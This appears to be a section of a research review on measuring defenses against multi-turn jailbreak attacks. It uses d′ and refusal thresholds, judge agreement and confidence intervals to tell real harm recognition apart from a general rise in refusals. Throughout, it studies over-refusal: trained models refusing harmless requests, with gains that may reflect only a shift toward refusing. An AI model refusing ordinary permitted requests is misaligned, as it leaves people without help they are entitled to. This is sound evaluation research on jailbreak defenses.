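Each value of d′ has a standard error of about 0.1, so a change needs to be around 0.3 to stand out from sampling error. By that standard, the rule-rewarded Llama model showed no detectable change in its ability to tell MHJ attacks from harmless requests. If training had only lowered the model's threshold for refusing, by enough to produce its 54.4% refusal rate on XSB, its safe rate on MHJ would have been about 63%. The actual rate was 58.5%, so a shift toward refusal is enough to explain the whole gain.

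The judge-rewarded Llama model did improve, by 0.34 or 0.37 depending on which harmless test is used. On Qwen3, both new variants improved clearly on XSTest, but on XSB they improved by slightly less than the margin of error. Plain fine-tuning on Qwen3 looks worse than a pure shift, because refusals on XSB rose by 25 points while safety on MHJ rose by only 13.

The gains on MultiBreak, the automated benchmark, are much harder to attribute to a lower refusal threshold alone. With XSB as the harmless test, the rule-rewarded Llama model's d′ rose from 0.77 to 1.71. A lower threshold by itself would have given a safe rate of about 81%, but the actual rate was 96.6%.

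These values are only illustrative. The harmful conversations come from one source and the harmless requests from another, so d′ partly measures how different the sources are. The harmless requests are also mostly single messages, and a model might treat a long conversation differently whatever its subject. Switching between XSB and XSTest moves the untrained Llama model's d′ between 0.22 and 0.98, a larger change than any training in the table produced.

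The judge-rewarded model can steer the user toward something harmless without refusing, and a vague or useless answer to a harmful question also counts as safe. On MT-Bench, which rates conversation quality from 1 to 10, the judge-rewarded Llama model's score fell from 6.20 to 5.21. Its d′ may be higher partly because its answers are less informative, which the two over-refusal tests might not detect.

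### Shifts in other models

Instructions alone can move a model's threshold without improving its recognition of harm. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with eight families of system prompt, such as prompts that put refusal first and prompts that put direct answers first. They calculated d′ from refusals of harmful and harmless requests, together with a measure of the threshold:

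*c* = −½ × [*z*(refusal rate on harmful requests) + *z*(refusal rate on harmless requests)]

A lower *c* means a model is more willing to refuse, and all 13 models had a lower *c* with the refusal prompts than with the answer prompts. Prompt family explained about 29% of the variation in *c* that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% for d′. More explicit instructions made models refuse more without reliably making them better at telling the requests apart.

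Gupta and Tanwisuth changed prompts and not weights, and they used single requests, so their result doesn't establish what fine-tuning does. It does bear on Ma and colleagues' variants, which come with a system prompt of their own. On Qwen3, the rule-rewarded variant's prompt made the untrained model safer on MHJ, but it also raised refusals of XSB from 15.6% to 37.9%. With XSB, d′ barely moved, going from 0.25 to 0.23. (With XSTest it rose from 0.70 to 0.97, which is within the margin of error.)

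The results from Lu and colleagues allow a similar calculation for SafeMTData. Plain fine-tuning on SafeMTData raised Llama-3-8B's refusals from 6.8% to 27.2% on XSTest and from 13.7% to 57.3% on PHTest, a set of machine-written harmless prompts. The next table compares the attack success rates after training with those that a lower threshold alone would produce.

| Attack | Before training | After training | Shift alone, from XSTest | Shift alone, from PHTest |
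|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 58.5% | 19.5% | 25% | 14% |
| Crescendo | 34.0% | 8.0% | 10% | 5% |
| Red Queen | 25.0% | 0.5% | 6% | 3% |

For ActorAttack and Crescendo, the actual rates fall between the two predictions, so the model may have learned little about harm from the attack conversations. Red Queen's rate fell somewhat further than predicted. These results weaken the earlier evidence that protection carried over from ActorAttack to the other two attacks, at least for plain fine-tuning on this model.

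But a general shift toward refusal can't easily explain why training on SafeMTData cut X-Teaming's success on Qwen-2.5-7B by only 2%, since a model that refused more of everything should have refused more of X-Teaming's messages too. Perhaps those messages seem so harmless that even such a model answers them, or X-Teaming's many retries hide the effect. Rahman and colleagues also trained their own models, which may not have become as likely to refuse as Lu and colleagues' models did.

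### How far judges agree

The attack success rates in these calculations depend on a judge's verdicts. Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and found that, on the same conversations, its verdicts matched those of HarmBench's classifier in 84.5% of cases and those of Llama Guard 3 in 69.1%. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, the HarmBench classifier's verdicts matched people's 93.2% of the time.

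On 200 conversations, 84.5% agreement means 31 conflicting verdicts. If the conflicts cancel out, both judges will report nearly the same attack success rate, but if one judge marked all 31 as harmful, the rates will differ by 15.5 points. Agreement can also be high by chance when most attacks succeed. Two judges who each marked a random 90% of conversations as harmful would agree 82% of the time.

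Ma and colleagues used a measure that corrects for this, the φ coefficient:

φ = (*p*₁₂ − *p*₁*p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of replies that each judge marks harmful, and *p*₁₂ is the share that both do. The correlation φ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Six outside judges correlated only moderately on 3,738 conversations with the rule-rewarded Qwen3 model. This may understate how often they agreed, because the model rarely failed. If two judges each mark 10% of replies as harmful and agree on 90% of all replies, φ is only 0.44.

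The choice of judge affects the safe rates much more than the gains from training. The untrained Llama model's safe rate on MHJ ranged from 38.0% with GPT-5-mini to 60.3% with Llama Guard 3, but the gain from rule-rewarded training stayed between 17 and 24 points with all six judges. The d′ results were also similar across judges. With XSB as the harmless test, d′ for the rule-rewarded Llama model stayed level or fell slightly under every judge, while d′ for the judge-rewarded model rose by 0.26 to 0.49.

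Ma and colleagues say their method kept its lead under all six judges, but they make the strongest form of this claim only for the rule-rewarded variant. On Qwen3, that variant came first or second in all 25 combinations of five extra judges and five test sets, while the judge-rewarded variant fell outside the top two in nine. On MHJ, the rule-rewarded variant beat the strongest existing method by a small margin, 2.6 points averaged over the five judges.

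### How large a difference must be on 200 goals

Even a perfect judge leaves uncertainty about the attack success rate, because researchers test only a sample of possible goals. The approximate 95% confidence interval for a rate *p* on *n* goals is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If an attack succeeds on 60 of 200 goals, the rate is 30% and the interval runs from about 24% to 36%. Comparing two models adds the uncertainty of both:

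margin for a difference = 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

For attack rates of 30% and 20%, the margin of error on the difference is 8.4 points, so the ten-point difference barely exceeds it. Near 50%, the margin is almost 10 points. For rates of 10% and 5%, it is about 5 points, as large as the difference itself. These margins double on the 50 goals that some papers use for Crescendo.

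Researchers can measure the difference between two models more precisely with the same 200 goals if they attack both models with each goal and publish the result for each one. Suppose successful attacks fall from 60 to 40 because the second model resists 30 goals that the first did not, but fails on 10 that the first resisted. The margin of error then shrinks from 8.4 points to about 6, because goals that are hard or easy for both models no longer add noise.

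Transfer ratios are less certain than the rates used to calculate them. The earlier invented example gave a ratio of 0.33, but with 200 goals per test, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.5. None of these intervals accounts for variation between training runs, which researchers can measure only by training the same defense several times.

### Harmless dialogues in the training data

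The harmless dialogues that developers mix into the training data should limit a general shift toward refusal, and refusals would presumably have risen more without them. But Ma and colleagues' harmless dialogues match the attacks in form and length but not in subject, and adding more of them reduced over-refusal only slightly.

Lu and colleagues have stronger evidence that the right harmless data helps. Over-refusal rose sharply under their plain fine-tuning, even with two parts ordinary dialogue to one part attack data. For X-Boundary, they added harmless requests that sound dangerous, paired with helpful answers, and a training objective that separates the model's internal representations of refusals from those of the helpful answers.

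| Stage of training, Llama-3-8B | ActorAttack success | XSTest refusals | PHTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message attacks | 36.5% | 12.0% | 26.0% |
| Multi-turn attacks added | 16.5% | 23.6% | 52.0% |
| Harmless but alarming requests added | 15.0% | 14.0% | 35.3% |
| Separation objective added | 16.5% | 8.4% | 28.7% |

The last two steps removed most of the extra refusals without letting more ActorAttack conversations succeed. If the model had only shifted its refusal threshold, ActorAttack would have succeeded 54% of the time with a shift that matched the final XSTest figure, and 38% with one that matched PHTest. The model therefore got better at separating ActorAttack's conversations from harmless requests. Part of the improvement may come from familiarity with alarming but harmless prompts, although XSTest's questions are hand-written and the added prompts came from a machine-written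 set.

Training on harmless data can also weaken a defense. On Mistral-7B, adding the alarming but harmless requests raised Red Queen's success rate from 11.5% to 30.0%, and adding the separation objective lowered it to 13.5%. Lu and colleagues found that without this objective, 500 such requests could remove nearly all the protection against multi-turn attacks. They used between 50 and 500, depending on the model.

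### Matched pairs of conversations

Measuring how often a model wrongly refuses late in a conversation requires harmless conversations with many turns. Yuan and colleagues made a test of this kind, MS-XSB, with 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each, all harmless in context. DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with 70% of the prompts over the first five turns but 56% over all twenty. Some scenarios have fictional settings much like those attackers use as cover. MS-XSB has no harmful versions of them for comparison, so a model that refuses may be overcautious or may have learned a sensible suspicion of such stories.

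A better test would pair each harmful conversation with a harmless one that is as similar as possible, as XSTest does for single questions. In one pair, the theater director discusses the butler's scenes for five messages, then asks either who the murderer is or how many costumes the butler needs. In another pair, both conversations end with "So did he do it?", but one is about the new novel and the other is about an old one whose ending the chatbot may reveal. To get the second pair right, the chatbot has to use the earlier messages. The tester would supply the same earlier replies wherever the two conversations overlap, so that only the intended difference could affect the result.

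Suppose a model refuses 40% of the harmful conversations and 20% of their harmless partners before training, which gives a d′ of 0.59. After training, it refuses 70% of the harmful ones. If training only lowered its threshold for refusing, it would now refuse about 47% of the harmless partners. If it instead refuses 25% of them, d′ has risen to 1.20, and the model has become better at telling the two apart.

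Researchers could build one set of pairs from ActorAttack conversations and another from X-Teaming's, then use both to test a model trained on SafeMTData. If d′ rose only on the ActorAttack pairs, the model would have learned to recognize harm only in the kind of conversation it trained on. If refusals rose on both sets while d′ stayed level, the apparent protection would be a general shift toward refusal. With 200 pairs in a set, a change in d′ of about 0.4 would be distinguishable from sampling error. Detecting a change of 0.2 would require about 800 pairs.
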